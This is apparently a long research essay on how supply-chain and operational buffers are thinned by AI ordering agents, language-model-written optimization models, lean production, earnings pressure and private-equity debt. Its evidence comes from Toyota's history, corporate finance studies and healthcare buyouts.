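The best setup in the same study cost up to 80% less than teams of students. But over 30 runs with identical customer demand, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644 in the worst run. Small differences in early orders grew as they passed up the supply chain and over the weeks. Taking a majority vote among 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not fix this. An ordering agent can therefore create shocks that someone else's buffer has to absorb.

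A hard budget for each agent reduced GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%, because it stopped agents from placing huge orders after they ran out of stock. The same limit might stop agents from stocking up before a real shortage, but Long and colleagues did not test this.

### When a language model writes the objective

In the cases so far, people chose the objective. Companies can now also describe a planning problem in ordinary language and have a language model write the mathematical objective, the constraints and the code. This adds a way to lose slack, because the model may leave out a cost even when a manager has stated every cost correctly.

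*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a workforce plan that should count the costs of wages, hiring and firing. If the model omits the cost of firing, the program may repeatedly fire and rehire people as demand changes. Suppose a month's wage is 10, firing someone costs 20 and hiring a replacement costs 5. Keeping an idle worker through a quiet month costs 10 and replacing them costs 25, so with the full objective the program keeps the worker. Without the firing cost, replacing them appears to cost 5, so the program fires them. The optimizer has worked correctly, but the company loses a spare worker because the model left out a cost.

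Some of their other examples affect buffers more directly. A chemical plant may require that a tank never fall below a safety level. If the language model turns that constraint into a small penalty, the program may let the tank run low to save money. In another, planners want to place emergency facilities to minimize response time in the worst disaster, but the language model minimizes the average response time instead. A sign error can make the program reward shortages.

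These are illustrations, not records of real layoffs or accidents. To find out how often such errors occur, Li and colleagues gave 484 textbook-style problems to 13 language models, and experts checked all 6,292 results. They found errors in the objective in 92 results (about 1.5%) and errors in the constraints, which would include a missing minimum for stock or staffing, in 571 (about 9%). The counts do not show how many of these errors would reduce slack, and some would presumably increase it.

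The figures are probably too high for the best current models on simple problems. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they would have made too few mistakes for a useful study, but note that such models can still fail on harder problems. Company planning problems are often harder than textbook ones, so the rate in real use could be higher or lower.

Ordinary testing can miss a dropped term, such as a penalty for shortages. A common test compares the program's answer with a known correct one. If the test day has no shortage, the penalty adds nothing to the cost, so a program without it can give the right answer and fail only when supplies run out. Experts found structural errors in 1% to 31% of the results that matched the correct answer, depending on the language model.

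OptArgus is a team of AI agents that checks the objective, variables, constraints and code separately. It scored 0.54 for detecting errors in the objective, compared with 0.40 for a single AI checker, on a scale where 1 means catching every error with no false alarms. Relying on either to protect a hospital's reserve of nurses would be unwise. A person who knows the ward could do better by asking what would happen under the plan if a fifth of the staff were ill.

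### Infrastructure and the speed of response

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, argue that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They say AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, transport safety and communications networks, while itself depending on power, water and telecommunications. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, a change that has left them struggling with cyber threats ever since.

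Their main concern about slack is that they expect AI to displace human workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. Workers who know how to run a system by hand are a buffer against software failure, but a forecast that this buffer will shrink is weaker evidence than a count of operators before and after a utility installs AI.

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI systems handle the kinds of variation in their training data but struggle with cascading failures and surprises, so keeping people on hand might matter. They would let AI balance a power grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow, but would require human approval for decisions such as how to restore service. They also concede that stress and information overload impair human judgment in a crisis, so having people on hand doesn't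 guarantee a good response.

The argument that AI can add resilience is mostly about speed. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) describe agents that detect a disruption, check inventory buffers, recalculate production schedules and begin buying from another supplier. They write that this cycle once took days and can now take minutes. Metzger works for SAP, which sells business software, but the argument is reasonable. A factory that needs a week to find a new supplier has to hold a week's more stock than one that can find a supplier immediately, so faster planning could allow smaller buffers without reducing protection.

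Gieger and Metzger acknowledge that greater autonomy does not automatically bring resilience. Much of their support consists of projections, such as the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that AI agents could shorten decisions from weeks to hours. Neither that estimate nor the field results from Alibaba and Amazon show a supply chain handling a major disruption better than before while holding less stock.

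Fast rerouting also works only if another supplier has slack. Gieger and Metzger warn that companies with similar data and similar planning logic could all turn to the same suppliers, transport or inventory at once. For example, ten factories might each cut their stock because they can switch to the same backup supplier within minutes. If they all switch at once and that supplier has spare capacity for only two, the other eight will soon run out of parts.

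## Was lean production meant to remove buffers?

Factories ran with very little stock decades before they had AI planners. Many copied methods that Toyota had developed since the 1940s and that Western writers later named lean production. Toyota and its imitators used similar tools, often for different purposes, so their record is an early test of whether the method or the objective reduces buffers.

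### The Toyota Production System

The engineer Taiichi Ohno built the system for Toyota, which sold too few cars to profit from long production runs. According to *To Pull or Not to Pull* (Hopp and Spearman, 2004), he got the idea for just-in-time production from American supermarkets, where customers take what they need and the store refills the shelf. In the factory, each process takes parts from the one before it, which then makes only enough to replace them. This requires small batches, so Toyota learned to switch its machines quickly from one part to another. On large presses, the switch took two to three hours in 1945 and 15 minutes by 1962.

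Toyota (1973) explained leveled production, one of its principles, in a training handbook. Building one model at a time creates unnecessary work at earlier stages, even though it may look most efficient at the final assembly plant. Suppose a plant builds 400 cars a day and half of its cars need leather seats. If it builds all the leather-seat cars on alternate days, the seat maker needs either the capacity to make 400 seats on those days or a stock of 200. If the plant mixes the two kinds every day, the seat maker can make 200 a day and hold almost no stock.

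Workers can also pull a cord to stop the line when they find a fault or fall behind. In the handbook's example, a worker needs 70 seconds for a job when the line allows 60. The line should stop for ten seconds every time until supervisors find a way to shorten the job, because a rushed worker would pass on bad parts.

Toyota UK's *Toyota Glossary* lists three faults that Toyota tries to remove: *muda* (waste, or activity that adds cost but no value), *mura* (unevenness) and *muri* (overburden of people or equipment). A manager who cuts staff until the remaining workers can't keep up has reduced waste by adding overburden.

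The handbook treats excess stock as the largest source of waste. A factory with too much stock needs a warehouse, then forklifts, then people to guard and count the stock. Stock also hides problems. If a machine makes a bad part, a worker can take a good one from the pile beside it, and nobody has to fix the machine. Toyota compared this to taking painkillers for chronic appendicitis instead of having surgery. Western writers often compared cutting stock to lowering the water in a river to find the rocks.

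Toyota kept some buffers on purpose. Its website describes a minimum stock of parts at the assembly line, and enough finished parts at each earlier process to last until that process can replace what the next one took. The handbook also accepts idle machines, since running them all at full capacity would only pile up goods that nobody had ordered. It is much stricter about labor, where an improvement counts as a real saving only if the job needs fewer people. These buffers suit the variation of an ordinary working day, but the parts stocks would do little to help if a supplier's factory burned down.

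### Stock, capacity or time

Hopp and Spearman state in *The lenses of lean* (2021) that variability always needs a buffer, which can be any mixture of stock, capacity and time. This principle explains much of what happened when other firms copied Toyota. A furniture maker with irregular orders can store finished tables, keep spare machines or make customers wait. If it stops storing tables while orders stay irregular, it will need more machines or its customers will wait longer. A hospital can't store operations, so it has only capacity and time. The Missouri hospital with full operating rooms used its patients' and surgeons' time as the buffer until it left one room empty.

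A small increase in how busy a machine is can make jobs wait much longer. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average job length, where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. The average wait is 4 job lengths when the machine is busy 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% therefore gets 19% more work out of the machine but makes the wait almost five times as long.

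A firm can shrink all three buffers together only by reducing variability, as Toyota did by leveling production. Inventory can therefore fall either because the factory needs less protection from variability or because it has become less protected, and a balance sheet doesn't show which.

### How lean became a way to cut stock

The first English-language paper on Toyota's system appeared in 1977, and American professors began publishing books about it in 1981. R. W. Hall wrote the first of these books and followed it with *Zero Inventories* (1983), which *To Pull or Not to Pull* cites. John Krafcik, a researcher who compared car factories around the world, coined the term "lean" in 1988. He had first considered calling Toyota's approach "fragile" because it used so few buffer stocks. *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), a book from the same research program, popularized the term "lean".

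Hopp and Spearman complain that books for managers repeatedly simplified the ideas behind lean production, which led to serious misunderstandings. Toyota may have contributed to this. In a 1990 interview, Ohno claimed that the company had chosen misleading terms so that American rivals would not understand its production system.

Inventory was also easy to measure. *Taking the Measure of Lean* (2011), by a researcher who had studied the subject for 29 years, explains that inventory became the usual measure because people can see it on the factory floor and auditors check it in the accounts of listed companies. Reducing inventory also frees cash and raises return on assets. The article also reports that the long-term results of large, admired companies were mixed and mostly not good, and that managers misused the measure. *Once upon a time … how Toyota became number one*, a chapter from a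 Western book on lean, describes just-in-time as creating flow "by eliminating all inventory", which goes further than Toyota's own account.

By 2022, White House economists were blaming less resilient supply chains on the removal of extra stock and of people with the time and skills to solve problems. Their *Building Resilient Supply Chains* argues that this was not inevitable, and that public and private policies had weakened firms' incentives to keep such reserves. The evidence in this section is stronger on what writers taught and managers measured than on how many factories cut stock before reducing their variability.

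### The defense that managers misread lean

Defenders of lean reply that critics are describing a misreading of it. Planet Lean, the magazine of an association of lean institutes, disagrees with Hopp and Spearman by name, arguing that the amount of stock a factory needs results from many decisions about getting things where they are needed, and that limits on stock do not define the system. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes the method, says the goal could equally be quality, shorter waits or happier customers.

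Toyota's texts support only part of this defense. They show that Toyota worked on the causes of variability, which a manager with a target for stock could easily skip. But Western managers who saw lean as a way to cut costs read it correctly. According to the handbook, the purpose is to reduce costs, and every improvement must do so. Ohno held that raising efficiency makes sense only when tied to cost reduction, and Toyota UK still explains waste partly in terms of finance and storage costs.

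The defense also can't explain shortages at Toyota, which presumably understood its own system.

### The 1997 fire

On 1 February 1997, a fire at Aisin Seiki destroyed the production lines that made nearly all of Toyota's proportioning valves. Almost every Toyota needed one of these valves, which help prevent skidding. *Toyota Motor Shows Its Mettle After Fire Destroys Parts Plant* (Reitman, 1997) reported that most Toyota plants held a four-hour supply. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) put the stock at two or three days, perhaps because its figure also included valves outside the plants.

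Practically all of Toyota's assembly plants were shut on 4 and 5 February. Mitsubishi, which had about two days' supply of the same valves, also closed some lines. Isuzu, which had five days' supply and also built models that used other valves, kept running.

Toyota had expected to wait more than two weeks for even partial production at Aisin. Instead, 62 firms began preparing to make the valves on general-purpose machines. The parts maker Denso freed about 40 machines by sending other work elsewhere, and a sewing-machine company spent about 500 hours adapting one machine to make 40 valves a day. A small supplier made the first replacements within about three days, and all the assembly plants were back to normal by 10 February. Toyota lost production of about 70,000 vehicles but made up most of it with overtime and extra shifts. The group had very little stock, so its buffer was other firms'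 capacity and Toyota's own later working hours.

Nishiguchi and Beaudet accept that just-in-time is fragile but argue that its fragility is useful. Small problems quickly stop production, so firms constantly practice solving them and can use the same skills in a disaster. The fast recovery is good evidence that firms had these skills, but weaker evidence that thin stocks produced them, because the study has no comparison group and relies on interviews with managers at six of the firms involved. Suppliers also had strong reasons to help, since they were losing millions of yen a day and could have lost future business by refusing. The fire had also hit only one factory, so everyone else's machines were intact.

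A Toyota manager called relying on one supplier with almost no stock a calculated risk, but the company acknowledged that it had not accounted for the risk of fire. Aisin made 32,500 valves a day, at 770 to 1,400 yen each, so by a rough calculation ten more days of stock would have tied up at most 455 million yen. If holding stock costs 10% of its value a year, the extra stock would have cost at most about 45 million yen annually. Nishiguchi and Beaudet estimated the unavoidable losses at 20 to 30 billion yen. Preventing just 10 billion yen of those losses would have justified the extra stock if such a fire happened more often than about once every 220 years.

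Their reply is that a car has over 30,000 parts, and nobody knows in advance which one will go missing. The arithmetic supports them. If parts make up half the price of a car, holding ten days' stock of every part would have cost Toyota roughly 18 billion yen a year, which would have been worthwhile only with nearly two such fires every year. A buffer was worth its cost for the valve but not for every part, so the practical problem was to choose which parts to protect.

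After the fire, Toyota's executives decided the balance was already right. One of them, Kosuke Ikebuchi, said, "We relearned that our system works," and pointed to the cost of duplicating expensive machines.

### Chip stocks and the shortage of 2021

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 changed that view. They damaged many suppliers at once, so healthy firms could not simply step in as they had in 1997, and Toyota needed about four months to restore normal production in Japan and six months abroad. According to Shirouzu's *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* (2021), the company then drew up a list of 500 priority items and required suppliers to hold two to six months of computer chips, depending on how long new ones took to arrive. Toyota paid for this by giving back part of the price cuts it demands from suppliers each year. Its finance chief gave a lower figure of one to four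 months in Toyota Times' *An Upward Revision Based on Doing "What We Should Do"* (2021).

The stocks proved useful ten years later, when carmakers worldwide ran short of chips. According to Fortune (2022), General Motors had cut production by 278,000 cars by May 2021, while Toyota's US lines ran at close to 90% of capacity through June. The stocks probably weren't the only reason, since Toyota's finance chief also credited close contact with suppliers and giving them reliable production plans. Toyota had also designed and made some of its own chips for three decades.

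A Toyota spokesman called the arrangement "a classic lean solution", since lean is supposed to reveal bottlenecks. But if a four-hour supply of valves and a four-month supply of chips are both lean, it is hard to see what stock level could count as evidence against the system.

The chip stocks are still some of the best evidence that the objective matters more than the method. Toyota kept just-in-time production but added a requirement for parts that would take too long to replace, and the buffer returned. But in August 2021, the company announced suspensions on 27 of its 28 assembly lines in Japan, some for only a day or two (Toyota, *Adjustments to Domestic Production in August and September*, 2021). The Japan Times (2021) reported that September's worldwide output would be 360,000 vehicles below plan, a cut of about 40%.

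A spokesperson said Covid outbreaks in Southeast Asia, where some key suppliers had their plants, were hurting Toyota more than the chip shortage, according to IndustryWeek's *Toyota Announces 40% Worldwide Production Cut Due Next Month* (2021). This fits Chachra's warning about shocks that nobody has planned for. Toyota had prepared for the kind of loss it suffered in 2011, but a stock of chips could not replace the parts it lost this time.

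The chip buffer had limits too. In *Changes to Production Plans for September and October 2021* (2021), Toyota cut another 330,000 vehicles from October's plan and named tighter chip supplies as one cause. A few months of stock can cover a short interruption, but in a longer shortage it mainly delays the stoppage.

By February 2022, Toyota had lowered its production forecast for the year from 9.3 million vehicles to 8.5 million (Toyota, 2022). It left its latest profit forecast unchanged at 2.8 trillion yen, helped by a weak currency, and apologized to customers for very long waits. Customers' waiting time had become the buffer, and relying on it cost Toyota little that year.

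## Do quarterly earnings and return-on-assets targets push managers to cut idle capacity?

Return on assets is a firm's yearly profit divided by the value of its assets. It is one of the figures that made cutting inventory attractive to Western managers. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year on assets of 100, a return of 10%. Its assets include idle machines worth 20, which cost 1 a year to keep. If the firm sells the machines and pays the money to its shareholders, it earns 11 on assets of 80, and its return rises to 13.75%. The increase is the same whether the machines were useless or a reserve the firm might need later.

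Now suppose the machines were a buffer against a shock that has a 2% chance of happening each year. The shock would cost the firm 150 without the machines and nothing with them, so selling them adds an average loss of 3 a year.

| | Keeps the machines | Sells them |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in an ordinary year | 10 | 11 |
| Assets | 100 | 80 |
| Return on assets in an ordinary year | 10% | 13.75% |
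| Average profit, counting the shock | 10 | 8 |
| Average profit divided by assets | 10% | 10% |

The sale is a mistake because it leaves the shareholders with an average of 9 a year instead of 10, even counting the 1 a year they earn by investing the 20 elsewhere at 5%. But the return on assets would not fall even if the board subtracted the average loss from earnings, because the sale also reduces the assets. A board that looks only at the reported figures will see an improvement in about 49 years out of 50.

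Consultants have recommended selling idle assets as part of an "asset-light" strategy, according to *Building Resilient Supply Chains*. It also reports that before the 1970s, only 16% of chief executives at S&P 500 companies had pay tied to measures such as earnings per share, share price or return on equity (profit divided by the shareholders' stake, which such a sale would also raise). By the 1990s, 47% did, and by 2021 the vast majority of chief executives at large corporations did. Managers paid this way had a reason to sell idle assets, but these figures don't measure how many did.

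### What finance executives say they would do

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked 401 finance executives what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% of those at listed companies said the company might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. Some 55% said it might delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 20% said it might sell investments or assets to record a gain.

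The questionnaire asked about maintenance, research and advertising in a single item, so we don't know how many companies would have left machines unserviced. Some did report deferring maintenance and delaying hiring, according to Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*. Only about 10% of the executives approached took part, and people may not do what they say they would. But Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher, since few executives like to admit destroying value.

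The answers make sense given the accounting rules. A firm subtracts the cost of a routine service or an idle worker's wages from profit immediately, but spreads the cost of a machine over many years. Skipping the service therefore raises this quarter's profit by its full cost, while scrapping a spare machine the firm already owns saves little beyond its upkeep. An earnings target pushes managers mainly to cut maintenance and staff, while a return-on-assets target also pushes them to cut stock and spare equipment.

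An earnings target can even increase a firm's stock of unsold goods. Graham and colleagues cite research arguing that firms overproduce to meet their targets. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of 100 and makes and sells 10 units. It assigns 10 of fixed cost to each unit and subtracts all 100 from profit. If it makes 20 units and still sells 10, it assigns 5 to each, subtracts 50, and records the other 50 as part of the value of its unsold stock. Leaving aside the cost of materials, its profit is 50 higher. The extra stock is slack, but it may not be what anyone needs in a shortage.

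### Firms that just meet their forecasts

*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) uses data on about 1,500 US listed firms from 1990 to 2018 to compare firms whose yearly profit just met analysts' forecasts with those that just missed. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the firms that just met them, and spending on administration, sales and advertising grew 3.5 points less. Investment in plant and equipment showed no clear difference, as expected from the accounting rules.

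These gaps are a sign that some firms cut spending to meet their forecasts, but Terry does not present them as the effect of meeting a target, since firms that are doing better can also meet their forecasts more easily. Earnings pressure might therefore reduce spare staff, whose wages are deducted directly from profit, but the gaps give little reason to think that it reduces spare plant.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries, using more than 400,000 yearly observations of private firms from 2001 to 2011. The private firms invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities. The gap in responsiveness was widest where share prices reacted most to earnings news, and it disappeared where prices did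 not react at all. This pattern is hard to explain unless stock market pressure plays some part.

The comparison assumes that private firms face less short-term pressure. The survey of finance executives casts some doubt on this, since 86% of its private firms might cut discretionary spending to meet a target, a slightly higher share than among the listed firms. But only 46 private firms took part, and they were unusually concerned about the conditions on their loans, so the pressure on them may come from debt.

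Investment is also a poor measure of idle capacity. A company that builds a second factory to meet rising orders may soon run both at full capacity, while a listed rival that builds nothing may have more idle machines.

### How investors treat slack

Studies of share prices come closer to measuring buffers directly. Barth, Berkovitch and Israeli (2026), in *The Information Content of Operational Effectiveness*, examine the cash conversion cycle, roughly the number of days between paying for inventory and collecting cash from customers. They treat a short cycle as a sign of a well-run firm and find that investors learn from it at quarterly earnings announcements, because it helps predict earnings and cash flows. But like a fall in inventory, a shorter cycle can mean the firm has cut a useful buffer.

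In *Demand-Supply Mismatches and Stock Market Reaction*, Hendricks and Singhal (2009) examined 276 announcements of excess inventory between 1990 and 2002 and found that share prices fell. This is weak evidence that investors dislike buffers, since such an announcement usually means that the firm misjudged demand. Alan, Gao and Gaur (2014) found that how productively US retailers used their inventory predicted their later share returns from 1985 to 2010, which suggests that investors did not fully understand the inventory figures when the retailers published them.

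Investors seem to value slack once something has gone wrong. Hendricks, Singhal and Zhang (2009), in *The effect of operational slack, diversification, and vertical relatedness*, studied 307 supply disruptions that listed firms announced between 1987 and 1998. Share prices fell less at firms with more slack in their supply chains, and fell more at firms that were more geographically diversified. The study probably understates the value of slack, because disruptions that slack prevented were never announced. But a smaller fall after a disruption doesn't show that investors had paid for the slack beforehand.

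The size of these falls gives a rough idea of how much protection shareholders should want. Across 519 disruptions, Hendricks and Singhal found that share value fell by an average of about 10% over two days. At 5% interest, the firm in the example is worth about 200 with its machines, so it would lose about 20. Keeping the machines costs its shareholders 2 a year, half in upkeep and half in interest they could have earned elsewhere. They should therefore want to keep them if doing so prevents at least one such disruption every ten years.

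The loss may be larger over a longer period. MHL News' *When good supply chains go bad* reports that shares in disrupted firms returned 33 to 40% less than their industry's over three years, starting a year before the disruption was announced. If the loss were 40%, the machines would be worth keeping even if a disruption happened only once in 40 years. But some of that loss probably had other causes, since the firms' operating income had already collapsed in the year before the announcement. Vinod Singhal, who worked on the research, still concludes that too much emphasis on cutting costs has removed too much slack from supply chains.

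### Benefits that leave no record

Firms find it hard to put a price on resilience because its main benefit is the harm it prevents. A factory's accounts show what it spent on checking its wiring, but not the fire that the checks prevented. *Building Resilient Supply Chains* classes resilience as "soft" information, which is hard to express in money terms and hard for outsiders to verify. Many companies also reward purchasing agents only for low quoted prices. An agent who switches to a cheaper supplier with longer delivery times gets credit for the saving, while the production manager has to deal with any delay.

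Managers may also leave before the shock comes. In Terry's data, about 12% of chief executives and finance chiefs left their posts each year. If the manager in the example is equally likely to leave, and the shock has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the probability that the manager will still be there when it arrives is only about one in seven. Missing an earnings target affects a career much sooner. One executive told Graham and colleagues, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

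A manager's early departure would matter less if investors could see the firm's exposure to the shock. With average profit down to 8, the firm would be worth 160 at 5% interest. Adding the 20 from selling the machines would give the shareholders 180, which is 10% less than the 200 they had before, and a manager who owned shares would bear part of that loss immediately. But if investors know nothing about the shock, they value the firm at 220, based on its profit of 11, and the shareholders appear to have 240, a gain of 20%.

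### The case that markets are not short-sighted

The economist Steven Kaplan has pointed out that people have complained about short-termism for decades, and that the damage should have shown up in American companies' profits by now but has not. This is a good argument about investment in general, but it is less convincing about tail risk, because a firm that sells its buffers should report higher profits until the shock comes.

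The legal scholar Mark Roe makes a similar argument about research. In *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact* (2022), he notes that corporate research spending has been rising faster than the economy, which is hard to reconcile with claims of severe cutbacks. In *Stock Market Short-Termism* (2022), he adds that findings about one group of firms need not hold for the whole economy, because a private company may take up a project that a listed one drops. This point about private companies applies less well to slack. If a listed company sells a spare machine to a private firm that runs it all day, the machine produces output but no longer provides spare capacity.

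Terry used a model to estimate how pressure to meet profit targets affects the whole economy. The model assumes that managers like to spend more on research than their shareholders want, because it makes their firms bigger. In the model, the pressure limits this spending and raises the value of the average firm by about 1%. But society benefits more from research than the firms do, so the same pressure lowers economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year. A similar argument may hold for slack. If managers like having spare staff and equipment more than their shareholders do, some pressure to cut this capacity is good for shareholders, even if it is bad for everyone who depends on the firm in an emergency. No one seems to have estimated these effects for slack.

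Roe makes his best argument in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022), where he distinguishes problems caused by short time horizons from problems, such as climate change, in which firms do not bear the harm they cause. Longer horizons would do little about the second kind. The utility that held no spare transformers is an example of the second kind, so even a perfectly patient shareholder would have approved of its choice.

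The firm with the idle machines has the opposite problem, because its own shareholders bear the loss and would want to keep the machines if they understood what they were for. Better information or a longer wait for bonuses could help. Real companies probably have both problems, and we can't tell from studies of investment and research how much slack each problem removes.

### Reporting twice a year

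The US is debating whether to let companies report less often. In September 2025, President Trump recommended ending compulsory quarterly reports, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). In May 2026, the stock market regulator, the SEC (2026), proposed letting listed companies report every six months instead. The SEC had tried half-yearly reporting once before and gone back to quarterly reports (Persson, *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, 2026).

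Zach (2026), in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*, describes opposition to the SEC's proposal as the largest any federal rule proposal has met. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a page from the campaign Keep It Quarterly, reports over 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that investor and adviser groups warned that some people would know more than others about a company's finances, and that costs would rise for advisers and their clients. In late November, while the rule was still a proposal, a group of professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

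Semiannual reporting would probably do little to preserve slack. A company that reports half as often has fewer deadlines at which to put off maintenance. But Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports* (2026) notes that firms might keep issuing earnings releases every three months. Terry found spending cuts at firms close to their yearly forecasts, and those forecasts would remain. The firm that sold its machines would show the same higher return on either schedule, and nearly all its reports would cover periods without a shock.

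## Do debt and private-equity ownership thin operating buffers?

A company can survive missing an earnings target, but it has to pay interest on its debts even in bad years. Private-equity firms buy companies with money from investors and lenders, and usually sell them within three to seven years. In a typical leveraged buyout, lenders supply most of the purchase price, and the company itself has to repay them. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) explain in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* that the fund's managers earn most of their pay from a 20% share of any increase in the company's value.

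One of their examples is HCR ManorCare, a chain of US nursing homes that the Carlyle Group bought in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it debt. Four years later, Carlyle sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain began paying rent on them. It eventually could not pay its rent and interest and entered bankruptcy in 2018. A company that owns its buildings can borrow against them in a bad year, so the sale also removed a financial reserve.

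### A company with and without debt

Debt can thin buffers in two ways. Interest takes cash that could pay for spare staff and stock. Limited liability means a company's owners can lose no more than they have invested, so lenders and the public bear part of any very large loss.

Suppose a company has assets of 100 and earns 10 a year after spending 1 on a buffer. Without the buffer, it would face a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that destroys assets worth 80. The table compares owners who put in all 100 with owners who put in 30 and had the company borrow 70 at 8% interest.

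| | No debt | Debt of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly interest | 0 | 5.6 |
| Cash left in an ordinary year | 10 | 4.4 |
| Cash left in a bad year, when earnings fall to 4 | 4 | −1.6 |
| Owners' loss in the disaster | 80 | 30 |
| Lenders' loss in the disaster | 0 | 50 |
| Owners' average yearly loss if they drop the buffer | 1.6 | 0.6 |

In a bad year, the indebted company is 1.6 short, and dropping the buffer would reduce the shortfall by 1. The company might drop it even if its owners wanted to keep it.

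The last row shows why owners with debt might not want the buffer. Without debt, owners pay 1 a year for it and avoid an average loss of 1.6. With debt, they still pay 1 but avoid an average loss of only 0.6, so they gain 0.4 a year by dropping the buffer, while the lenders lose an average of 1.

Lenders who expect the buffer to disappear can protect themselves by charging 1 more a year in interest, and the owners would then do better to promise to keep the buffer. But lenders have to be able to check that promise, and a promise to keep spare nurses is probably harder to check than a promise to keep buildings. Patients and neighbors can't protect themselves this way because they have no loan contract to renegotiate.

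### Nursing homes

Gupta and colleagues studied about 12,400 for-profit US nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private-equity firms bought. They compared changes at the bought homes after their sale with changes at the other homes. Frontline nursing staff's hours fell by about 3%, or five minutes per patient per day, which is roughly one eight-hour shift a day in a home with 100 patients. Registered nurses' hours rose by 10%, but these nurses do a small share of the work, and total spending on nurses still fell by 2 to 2.5%.

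Meanwhile, interest payments more than tripled and building rent rose by 77%. The homes' net income did not change, so money seems to have moved from staff to lenders, landlords and the funds. Staffing fell more at homes that already had large liabilities before the sale, as it would if debt were part of the cause. The age of the fund, a rough measure of how soon it had to sell, made no clear difference.

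An earlier version of the study also found that cash on hand fell by about 38% after a buyout, according to PESP, a group that campaigns on private equity. This would be a serious loss, because cash is the most general kind of slack. But the revised version lowered the estimated rise in interest payments from 325% to 224%, so the fall in cash may also have been overestimated.

The study's best-known estimate is that going to a private-equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by 11%, or about 2 percentage points. Homes admitted healthier patients after a buyout, which could hide any harm. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so the researchers used distance to separate the home's effect from differences in its patients. They calculated that the loss of frontline nurses would account for only about 0.25 points of the increase, so the deaths are a poor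 guide to how much slack the homes lost.

Braun, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Performance of Private Equity–Owned US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, directly measured one buffer, stocks of protective equipment. In early July 2020, 64% of private-equity homes reported having at least a week's supply of medical gowns, compared with 88% of other for-profit homes. For N95 masks, the figures were 77% and 86%. Both gaps remained after adjusting for differences between the homes and their residents, but Covid death rates did not differ significantly. Because the data come from several months into the pandemic, low stocks could reflect heavy use or late deliveries as well as earlier decisions to hold less.

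### Hospitals

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private-equity firms with 259 similar hospitals, for up to three years before and after each purchase. Complications that patients acquired in the hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25% at the purchased hospitals relative to the others. These complications remained rare, increasing by about 5 per 10,000 stays. Infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in a large vein, rose by 38% even though the purchased hospitals placed 16% fewer lines.

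A later study by an overlapping team looked at staffing in 49 acquired hospitals. Miller, in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, reports that the number of full-time employees fell by 11.6% relative to similar hospitals, and that spending on salaries fell by 18% in emergency departments and 16% in intensive care. Deaths in emergency departments rose by 7 per 10,000 visits, from a baseline of 52. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports no significant difference in intensive care deaths, despite the similar cut in salary spending.

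The acquired hospitals also transferred more patients to other hospitals, relying on those hospitals' spare beds and staff to make up for part of their own lost capacity. If every hospital in a region cut staff in the same way, there might be nowhere to send patients during an epidemic.

Zirui Song, who co-wrote both hospital studies, found with colleagues that private-equity firms tend to buy financially healthier hospitals, although defenders of buyouts often say that they rescue struggling ones. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, which covers more than 21 million Medicare patients, offers a better argument for the buyers. At acquired hospitals, the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack was 1.4 percentage points lower, and death rates did not differ significantly for the other four conditions. Kannan and colleagues suggest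 that these hospitals may have treated healthier patients.

### Owners with money in reserve

A private-equity fund's investors promise it money, which it spends over several years. It may therefore have cash in a crisis when banks have stopped lending, so the companies it owns might need less of their own. Bernstein, Lerner and Mezzanotti tested this idea in *Private Equity and Financial Fragility during the Crisis*, using almost 500 British companies that private-equity firms had bought before the 2008 financial crisis. They compared each with companies of similar size, debt and profitability in the same industry.

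The companies owned by private equity cut investment less than the others during the crisis, spending 5 to 6% more on it. They also raised more new debt and more money from their owners, and were no more likely to go bankrupt. The investment gap was larger where the owner had more uninvested money when the crisis began, which is good evidence that the owners' reserves served as a buffer.

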